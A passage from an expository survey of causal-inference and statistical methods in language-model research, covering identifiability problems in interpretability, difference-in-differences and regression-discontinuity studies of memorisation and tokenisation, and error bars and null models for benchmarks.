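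An automated search for directions with large effects can easily find such a diagonal. When Makelov and colleagues ran one on the indirect object identification task, it found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues' earlier circuit analysis had found that the layer contributes almost nothing. The method can also succeed, since the same kind of search found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests of its role.

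The dormant route could also explain Peter Hase's finding that researchers can edit facts at layers where causal tracing did not locate them. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit Hase studied. An edit may therefore work by creating its own route, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

One could instead say that the layer does contain two directions that encode the concept, but their effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this describes the same mathematics but find it implausible, because such pairs would have to exist in nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts.

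### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

Before training a sparse autoencoder, a researcher chooses how many features its dictionary will have. If the features were the model's basic units, a large enough dictionary should contain all of them, and making it larger should not change them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two dictionaries for the larger Gemma 2 2B.

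Researchers added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations by supplying information it had been missing, which shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated features already there, and the researchers could substitute them for the features they resembled.

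Large dictionaries have a different fault, which is that their features can stand for combinations of simpler units. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could cover these with six features, two of which would be active for a blue square. With nine features, one per combination, only one would be active. Training penalises active features, so it favours the nine combinations. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in real dictionaries by training a second sparse autoencoder on the features of the first. A feature for "Einstein" split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

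A researcher who changes the Einstein feature and sees a different answer has measured a real effect, but another dictionary would have divided the same activations differently. Leask and colleagues suggest trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This advice is sensible if the dictionary is used as a tool, but following it means giving up the claim that the features are the model's own units.

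### Several explanations that fit equally well

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

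They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that reproduced the full network's answers perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved as each algorithm required under intervention. This search found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both algorithms.

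The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left it less spare capacity.

These totals overstate the disagreement because they count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations. However, two different algorithms also matched perfectly, and that result does not depend on how explanations are counted. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large language models but argue that someone would have to show why.

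Causal abstraction was supposed to be a stricter test, because it checks an algorithm's internal steps as well as its answers. It works as follows:

1. Propose an algorithm with an internal variable, such as whether two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.
2. Learn a reversible map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to the variable.
3. Swap those coordinates between two prompts, convert back, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

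Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Most researchers allow only linear maps, though the definition does not require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network under five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, every layer must preserve all the information about the input, every layer must be able to lead to every output, the algorithm's steps must fit the order of the layers, and the network must solve the task.

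The proof works because a sufficiently flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself. If the activations contain the whole input, the map can compute the algorithm's output and select an activation that makes the network produce it. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

The theorem does not cover untrained networks, which cannot solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues tested those separately. On indirect object identification, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, while linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. The flexible maps did badly on sentences with names absent from their training data, so testing on new names is one safeguard. Restricting the maps to linear ones also helps, but it assumes that networks encode the relevant information linearly, and other researchers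 have found concepts that seem to be encoded non-linearly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of this ambiguity. The first is underspecification, where the allowed explanations are so flexible that many fit the same evidence. The remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example by limiting a probe's capacity. The second is overdetermination, where the network itself contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour, as with the two neurons that copied the input. The remedy is to use a wider range of interventions.

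The paper associates underspecification mainly with probes and sparse autoencoders, and overdetermination with causal methods. But flexible maps are a case of underspecification, even though the method that uses them is causal, because restricting the maps removes the problem. The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Using a simpler probe does not address a backup pathway, and running more patching experiments does not fix a map flexible enough to fit any algorithm.

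### The proposed rule and its audit

Lin and Liu ask researchers who make causal claims to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about association.
2. Name the identification strategy.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of a result that would count against it.
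5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

For a circuit found by patching, the rule would require a researcher to write down, for instance, that no parallel route explains the result, and then test that claim. It does not require instrumental variables or any other econometric technique.

To show the need for this, they audited ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probes. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed assumptions in part and four did not state any. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so partly. When they extended the audit to 30 papers, none had such a section, and either 19 or 26 substituted validation for identification, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the two coders.

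The audit is weaker evidence than it appears. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and a single coder assessed them. In the extension, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. They couldn't tell from these whether a paper had a section on assumptions, so the count of zero out of 30 adds little evidence.

Agreement between the coders was also low, at 0.26 on whether papers disclosed assumptions and 0.43 on whether they substituted validation for identification, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu acknowledge these limits and do not offer the counts as estimates for the whole field. They also interpret the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. That interpretation is hard to accept because the coders had not read the main text.

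Several of Lin and Liu's descriptions of earlier work are also inaccurate. They report that Makelov and colleagues got the same effect from a second direction perpendicular to the correct one. The illusion actually comes from a single direction that combines a component that doesn't affect the network's output with a dormant one that can. Lin and Liu also criticize Wang and colleagues for not addressing this concern, but Wang's paper came first and patched whole attention heads, and Makelov and colleagues used its circuit as their reference.

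Lin and Liu call the study of dictionary sizes the only earlier work to identify and test an unstated assumption, but this overlooks work by Méloux and colleagues and by Sutter and colleagues. They also say the original sparse-autoencoder papers could not have anticipated that study's findings, but Leask and colleagues credit one of those papers with reporting in 2023 that features split as dictionaries grow. The proposed rule does not depend on these details, but the audit's judgements about individual papers do, so those judgements are worth checking before repeating.

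### What each kind of claim requires

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by Pearl's three-level ladder of causation, in which evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. The lowest level covers association, the middle level covers the effects of interventions, and the top level covers counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case. For example, if a user tricks a model into answering a harmful request, a counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse.

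| Claim | Usual evidence | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model uses this concept | A probe can predict it | An intervention on the concept that changes the output |
| This is the circuit for the behaviour | Patching the circuit changes the output | Evidence that the behaviour needs it, and that no other circuit would do |
| These features are the model's concepts | Accurate reconstruction with few active features | Conditions under which only one dictionary fits |
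| The model represents honesty in this direction | Adding the direction changes behaviour | The same effect on new kinds of prompt, without disturbing other concepts |

For the third row, Joshi and colleagues point to a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in several concepts. Under stated conditions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the autoencoder cannot separate them, however much data it has. Researchers can therefore use the assumption to decide which data to collect.

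Counterfactual claims, the top level of the causal ladder, are easier to test in a network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to justify calling something "the circuit", because this implies that there are no alternatives. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate requirement.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal interpretation than the method supported. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" do not count. Language models annotated the claims, and people checked some of the annotations. The codebook assigned words such as "encodes" to the top level even where researchers may mean only that a probe can find the information. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the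 result as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

### Objections

Some researchers would rather improve each method as its faults appear, and some past work supports this approach. Makelov and colleagues exposed dormant routes without any disclosure rule. Setting single neurons resolved the example with two copies of the input, and testing with new names exposed the flexible maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues in reply that most such fixes are statistical remedies, and that researchers would apply them more consistently if they recognised them as such. The two positions are similar, since someone has to notice an assumption before designing a method that tests it.

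A realist holds that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can currently show which one. This view is more plausible for networks than for economies, because a network's weights fix every step of its computation. In the example with two copies, better experiments ruled out every explanation except the true one. Realists still need identification to tell which algorithm they have found. There may also be several correct descriptions of a network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different basic entities but make identical predictions.

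Pragmatists require only that an explanation help people predict and control a model. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for judging interpretability by success on tasks that stand in for the final goal, which guards against methods that score well only on internal measures. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended the search for directions against the charge of illusion, partly on the grounds that the directions it finds do predict and change behaviour. Other successes need no theory of identification either. For example, chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts that researchers extracted from a neural network.

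Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of prompts often doesn't carry over to others. An edited fact can revert when someone rephrases the question, and probes built on sparse-autoencoder features fail on new kinds of data. A pragmatist can respond by testing more widely, which may be enough for a tool that adjusts a model's tone. But a developer who disables the circuit behind a dangerous behaviour wants to know that the model can no longer produce it. Wider testing cannot assure them of this, because a backup pathway might become active only on untested prompts.

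## Natural experiments in training: difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity

Developers normally train a large language model once, so nobody sees the model that the same run would have produced without a certain book in the data or with a different token vocabulary. A second run could cost as much as the first, and chance differences between the runs could hide the effect of the change.

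Labour markets, like training runs, happen only once, so economists often look for a natural experiment. This is an event or rule, such as the Vietnam draft lottery, that exposed some people to a cause and spared others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Two designs for studying natural experiments, difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity, also suit the way engineers train language models.

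### Comparing changes instead of levels

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) examines whether ChatGPT changed earnings in the occupations most exposed to it. It starts from difference-in-differences, which takes the change in earnings in those occupations and subtracts the change in less exposed ones. Comparing only the exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would include everything else that happened to wages over that period. Comparing the two groups only after the release would include long-standing differences in pay.

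The result is the effect of ChatGPT only if earnings in both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. They can't observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they can check whether earnings in the two groups moved together before it arrived.

The same subtraction works for text. The table gives average log-probabilities per token, where a number closer to zero means that the model finds the text easier to predict:

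| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text the model has just trained on | −3.0 | −2.2 | +0.8 |
| Comparable text it has not seen | −3.0 | −2.8 | +0.2 |

The model improved by 0.2 on text it had never seen, because it was getting better at language in general. The remaining 0.6 comes from memorisation. These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so a gain of 0.6 makes each token about 1.8 times as probable.

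The groups don't have to start at the same level. If the unseen text were harder and went from −3.5 to −3.3, the answer would still be 0.6, but comparing only the final scores would give 1.1.

### What the Pythia models memorised

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines memorisation as the causal effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict it. A common alternative is to count a text as memorised if the model can complete it word for word from its opening. This assumes that the model would have failed without training on the text, which is reasonable for a long passage but not for a stock phrase. Retraining many models with and without a text shows how much models of that design memorise on average, not how much a particular model did. Influence functions apply to a particular model, but they assume that training has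 finished, so they cannot track memorisation during training.

Lesci and colleagues estimate an average for each batch, the group of texts that a model processes in one training step:

memorisation = [Y(trained, later) − Y(trained, before)] − [Y(unseen, later) − Y(unseen, before)]

Y is the average log-probability, "before" is the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) before training on the batch, and the unseen text comes from a validation set.

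They applied this to six models in the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had published the training data, the order in which the models saw it, and a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. The researchers scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences on these checkpoints, using a server with a single graphics processor. They treated all the batches between two consecutive checkpoints as one group.

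Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. The smallest model had no detectable memorisation once training had moved on to other text. In the others, memorisation faded after the model saw a text and levelled off after about 25,000 further steps. By the end of the first pass through the data, at step 95,000, memorisation of many groups of batches was no longer statistically detectable. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model was predictable from the 410-million-parameter model.

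The immediate effect of training on a text rose and fell with the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. It was therefore stronger early in training. By the end, however, the text the model had seen last had the strongest remaining effect. Lesci and colleagues explain that large early steps record new text strongly but also overwrite what came before. They suggest that developers put text they don't want memorised near the beginning of training.

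Pythia's developers had earlier found that the order of the data made no difference. Lesci and colleagues think the disagreement comes from the choice of measure and statistical method. Their results show that the measure matters, since counting correctly predicted tokens mostly missed the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model, while log-probability detected it.

The assumptions are easier to defend here than in economics. Text cannot affect a model before the model processes it, whereas workers may change their plans when they hear that a programme is coming. The developers also shuffled the data, so the model saw the texts in random order. There is therefore no equivalent of Ashenfelter's dip, in which people join a job-training course just after their earnings fall.

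If the validation set came from the same source as the training data, a simple comparison of the two groups' scores would already be unbiased. Taking differences still helps because the sets may not match exactly. Pythia's developers, for example, removed near-duplicates from the training data but not from the validation data. Taking differences also makes the estimate more precise. With groups of equal size, its variance is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the simple comparison, where ρ is the correlation between a text's scores at the two checkpoints. Texts that are hard at one checkpoint tend to be hard at the other, so ρ is probably high. At ρ = 0.9, the variance is a fifth of the simple comparison's.

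### Choosing the wrong comparison text

In October 2026, a randomised experiment showed how much the comparison group matters. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the original data and its order but inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The original model shows what would have happened without the insertions.

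Their estimate is also a difference between differences. They measured how much more probable each inserted document was under the new model than under the original, then subtracted the same difference for its partner. For 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, seeing a document once raised its log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token.

The partners also became more probable, by an average of 0.0243, even though neither model had trained on them. The model had presumably learned from inserted documents that resembled them. For arXiv papers, this spillover was 0.0421, larger than the 0.0232 effect of training on the paper itself. The parallel-trends assumption therefore fails if the comparison text comes from another field. When Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, their test wrongly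 identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

The experiment also supports Lesci and colleagues' account of the learning rate, but not their advice about order:

| When the model saw the document | Largest measured effect | Share left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% |

Early documents had a larger initial effect that then faded more, so early and later documents both ended with an effect of about 0.018. Banaei and colleagues attribute this balance to a learning rate that fell steadily to zero. In Pythia, a third of the learning-rate schedule remained at step 95,000. Whether early text has a weaker lasting effect may therefore depend on the schedule, so order alone isn't a reliable way to protect sensitive text.

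Banaei and colleagues' results also show why it makes sense to estimate averages. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. But the basic test caught only 3.8% of individual inserted documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen ones.

A related design compares two finished models instead of two points in training. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took 747 sentences from six novels and counted how often each appeared in the training data of OLMo-2 and Pythia. If repetition has a measurable effect, the model trained on more copies of a sentence should predict it better than the other model does. With models of about seven billion parameters, the correlation across the six books was −0.94. That correlation could arise without memorisation, because one model may predict Melville's prose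 better for other reasons and *Moby Dick* may also happen to be more common in its training data. When Nik Khah compared sentences only with others from the same book, the correlation shrank to −0.08, which was still statistically detectable (p = 0.016) but explained less than 1% of the variation.

### A cutoff in the vocabulary

Regression discontinuity uses a cutoff rule instead of a change over time. Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced it in a journal of educational psychology in 1960, and economists took it up later. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) lists drinking ages, income limits for social programmes and test scores for scholarships as common examples of cutoffs.

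Suppose a university gives scholarships to everyone who scores at least 80 on a test. Students who score 95 differ in many ways from students who score 50, but students who score 80 hardly differ from those who score 79. If later earnings jump at 80, the scholarship is the likely reason. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) defines the effect as the size of the jump:

effect = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

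Here X is the test score, c is the cutoff and Y is earnings. The design assumes continuity, meaning that average earnings would have changed smoothly across the cutoff if nobody had received a scholarship. This assumption fails if students can retake the test until they pass, or if the university also gives everyone above 80 a private tutor.

Language models have a cutoff of this kind in their vocabulary. In byte-pair encoding, a common way of choosing tokens, software starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The order of the merges ranks the tokens, and the process stops when the vocabulary reaches a size that engineers chose in advance, such as 32,000 tokens. A model reads "hello" as one token if it is in the vocabulary, and otherwise might read it as "he" and "llo".

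Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, measured how much the probability a model gives a string of characters changes when the string has its own token in the vocabulary. A perfect model would give "hello" the same probability whether it was one token or two. An untrained model that treats all 32,000 tokens as equally likely would give it a probability of 1/32,000 as one token and (1/32,000)² as two, a difference in log-probability of log 32,000, or about 10.4 nats.

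It would be misleading to compare all the tokens on the list with all the strings left off it, because the list favours frequent strings. Lesci and colleagues therefore compared tokens ranked just inside and just outside the cutoff. Developers rarely publish the tokens that would have come next, so the researchers built a list of 320,000, cut it at several points and trained their own models. They then fitted a regression to about 5,000 tokens around each cutoff:

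log-probability = α + β × (rank / 1,000) + ψ × (1 if the token is on the list, otherwise 0)

The slope β allows for the gradual decline with rank, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff. In a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000, the average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the cutoff and −10.60 just outside it. The difference of 2.88 nats means that being in the vocabulary made the same characters about 17 times as probable.

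The effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7, in a model with 850 million parameters and similar in one with 340 million, so it may not continue to shrink as models grow. In the smallest model, it fell sharply during the first 2,000 training steps and then slowly rose again, although one might expect a better model to depend less on how its text is split into tokens. The effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000, perhaps because the strings left out of a smaller vocabulary are more common, which gives the model more practice with them.

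Lesci and colleagues suggest that this could disadvantage languages whose words tokenisers split into many pieces. They trained and tested their models only in English, so this is still a hypothesis.

### What could break the design near the cutoff

Tokens have no way to move themselves across the cutoff, as a student might by retaking a test, and the engineers chose the cutoff before anyone had seen the model's results. The main risks instead come from the statistics and from the way tokens overlap.

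Ranks are whole numbers, so no token lies arbitrarily close to the cutoff. The regression has to extrapolate from tokens a little further away, and the estimate could depend on how many it uses. The estimates were unstable with fewer than 500 tokens around the cutoff, but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. Fitting a straight line could also make a bend in the relationship look like a jump. Lesci and colleagues tried more flexible curves and got similar estimates.

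Overlap between tokens is harder to deal with, because the design assumes that putting one token on the list does not affect the results for another, which economists call no interference. But if "hello" gets its own token, the token "he" appears less often in the training data. Lesci and colleagues left out any token that forms part of a longer one on the list. This removes the most obvious cases, but it could create a new difference between the two sides of the cutoff if it removes more tokens from one side than the other.

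The estimate also applies only at the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues think it may hold further away, because the fitted lines are nearly flat. But the effect was weaker with 8,000 tokens, so the estimate may not hold for very common words, which rank far above a cutoff of 32,000.

### Running experiments inside one training run

Researchers who can change the training data can run their own experiments instead of waiting for a natural one. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments during one training run of a model with the OLMo-2-1B design. The run used 210 billion tokens, and the experiments together changed 1.8% of the data. Five of them repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and all five reached conclusions similar to those of the original studies.

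In one experiment, researchers added the answers to benchmark questions to the training data. Adding four copies raised the model's accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and adding 144 copies raised it by 19 points. In another experiment, the model completed 74.4% of test passages word for word even though those exact passages were not in its training data, so exact completion does not prove that a model trained on a text.

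The experiments could have affected one another, which would again violate no interference. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this in advance:

1. Take a partly trained model and train it briefly on the data for one experiment.
2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments.
3. Repeat for each experiment, and then for all of them together.

To check that the test could detect a problem, they first tried it on benchmarks known to overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant effects of their own experiments on one another, apart from one experiment that the test did not suit. Overall ability also barely changed. The model scored 55.15% on 10,000 other questions, compared with 55.51% for the version without experiments.

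Short training runs might miss interactions that build up slowly, and the spillover between arXiv papers shows that the assumption can fail badly when the inserted texts resemble one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk also advise care with experiments that target similar behaviour. If the experiments are unrelated, this approach gives stronger evidence than a natural experiment because the researchers assign the treatment themselves. However, they have to choose their questions before training starts, whereas difference-in-differences can answer a question raised years later if the developer saved the checkpoints and the order of the data.

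### Few instrumental variables

Few studies use instrumental variables to explain a model's behaviour. The method helps when researchers cannot set a cause directly, but in a neural network they often can. More often, researchers apply AI to economics. For example, *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) uses language models to suggest instruments for questions such as how education affects wages.

One exception concerns search. Some search models rank text written by AI above human text with the same meaning. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, tested whether this happens because AI text has lower perplexity, which means that its words are easier to predict. They asked a language model to rewrite human documents and used the source of each version, human or AI, as the instrument. With a single yes-or-no instrument, the calculation reduces to the ratio from the draft lottery:

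effect of perplexity = (difference in relevance score) / (difference in perplexity)

Tests of six search models on three datasets produced 18 estimates. Sixteen were negative, as the explanation predicts, and ten of those were statistically significant.

The weak point is the exclusion restriction, which requires that rewriting affect the score only through perplexity. A rewrite could also make a document clearer or change its length, and the formula would count those effects as effects of perplexity. Human reviewers found little difference in quality between rewrites made with more and less randomness, though the less random ones had lower perplexity and higher scores. This supports perplexity as the explanation but does not rule out other effects of style.

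### Why the assumptions came with the method

In both papers, Lesci and colleagues name the causal quantity they estimate, number their main assumptions, and prove or explain how the data determine that quantity under those assumptions. The first paper, which won a best-paper award at the ACL conference in 2024, appeared two years before Lin and Liu asked interpretability researchers to adopt this practice.

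One reason is that these designs are hard to describe without their assumptions. A researcher has to choose a comparison group or a cutoff before calculating anything, and readers can immediately question that choice. SHAP software, by contrast, fills in missing inputs by default, so a user can get scores without considering what "missing" means. The question also stayed the same, unlike with influence functions, where the estimand changed. Researchers in both fields want to know what would have happened without the treatment, and Lesci and colleagues even used an existing econometric estimator and its software.

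Model training also provides good conditions for these designs, such as shuffled data and a cutoff fixed in advance. Using these designs does not make a result reliable when such conditions are missing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) applies difference-in-differences to four American and four Chinese models. It compares the gap between the two groups' refusal rates on political requests with the gap on other harmful requests. The main estimate is 18.4 percentage points, but about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four give an estimate at least that large. The estimate also fell to −0.9 when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

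## Standard errors and null models: telling a finding from chance

A gap between American and Chinese models' refusal rates, a difference in benchmark scores, or a pattern inside a network may be due to chance. Statisticians use the standard error to measure how much a score would vary from one sample of questions to another. Researchers can check a pattern against a null model, which is a comparison system that lacks the mechanism they are looking for, such as the same network with random weights.

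### Questions that come in groups

The developers of a benchmark could have written other questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set, and tries to estimate the model's average score on that larger set. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

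If a model gets 70% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error of its score is about 1.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 67.2% to 72.8%.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many reading tests ask several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview people who live near one another. They measure its cost with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. Suppose the 1,000 questions come in 100 groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. With m questions per group and a correlation of ρ, the design effect is

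1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

The standard error grows from 1.4 to 2.8 points, a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9. The interval now runs from 64.5% to 75.5%, and the 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 270 independent ones. If ρ were 1, each group would count as a single question and the standard error would be 4.6 points.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that works with groups of any size and estimates the correlation from the scores themselves:

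(clustered SE)² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. A pair increases the standard error if the model got both questions right or both wrong, and reduces it if the model got only one right. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both kinds of standard error for the company's models:

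| Benchmark | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (reading) | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (the same maths questions in several languages) | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three, which probably explains part of the difference between them.

### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, Miller advises analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. In an invented example, one model scores 65.5% on 5,000 maths problems and another scores 63.0%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The 2.5-point gap would have a standard error of about 1.0 if the models had answered separate sets of questions, but 0.7 if they answered the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. This reduction requires no extra data, and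 it arises because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

Miller also calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, and more if the questions come in groups. Asking a model each question several times also helps, but it doesn't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

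Miller warns against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to get steadier scores. At the lowest setting, a question that the model would otherwise answer correctly 60% of the time can become one it always gets right, and a question at 40% can become one it always gets wrong. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the part of the variance that sampling more answers to each question cannot remove.

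### When the benchmark is small

These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many benchmarks now have too few questions for this approximation. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were certainly 100%. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

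Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely before any data are seen. For a score of 20 out of 20, both give a lower limit of about 84%. The simulations gave the Bayesian method some advantage because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution. But when Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian method generally did no worse than the normal approximation. On small benchmarks with grouped questions, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked well.

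With 100 questions, ignoring how they are grouped can make confidence intervals much less accurate than using the normal approximation does. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many variants of each school maths problem. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct score only 51% of the time.

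Resampling whole templates, which is similar to clustering the standard errors, raised the share of intervals that contained the correct score to 85%. The same approach failed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. With 40 tasks from two projects, the intervals contained the correct score 53% of the time. With 40 tasks from one project they never did, because results from a single project contain no information about how much projects differ.

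Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With this correction, intervals for the single-attempt success rate contained the correct score at least 93% of the time on both benchmarks. The correction worked less well when a model got credit for succeeding in any of 16 attempts. For the ten-template version, those intervals contained the correct score 76% of the time.

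In 2024, Miller found few error bars on question-and-answer benchmarks. Practice has improved since then, but Bowyer and colleagues still considered error bars rare in 2025. The report on Meta's Llama 3 models included confidence intervals, though Miller thinks those for reading tests are probably too narrow. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist that asks authors to support their main claims with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. It also asks them to state their assumptions, such as normally distributed errors. Authors could state that assumption and still report an interval that is far too narrow because they overlooked groups in their data.

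### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed related to the photographs.

The error was failing to correct for multiple comparisons. Software divides a brain scan into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and tests each one. With a 5% threshold, 10,000 voxels of noise would produce about 500 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%.

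*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing about language. When they ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

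A correction for multiple comparisons removes the weak correlations. The probe's success on a random network is harder to dismiss because it has a real cause. The network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. That information comes from the text, and the network only preserves it.

The paper sorts the failures of interpretability research into four kinds:

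- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample or the random seed, or the researchers left out a correction.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen type describes the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the two neurons that copied the same input.
- Mismatch between estimand and claim: for example, treating a probe's success as proof that the network computes the concept.

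The correlations in the random BERT are an estimation error. Treating the probe's success as a discovery about BERT would be a mismatch between the evidence and the claim, which more data would not fix.

### Testing against randomised networks

The paper proposes a test that compares a trained network with random versions of itself:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
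2. Make B copies of the network with random weights and apply the method to each.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random copies for each task.

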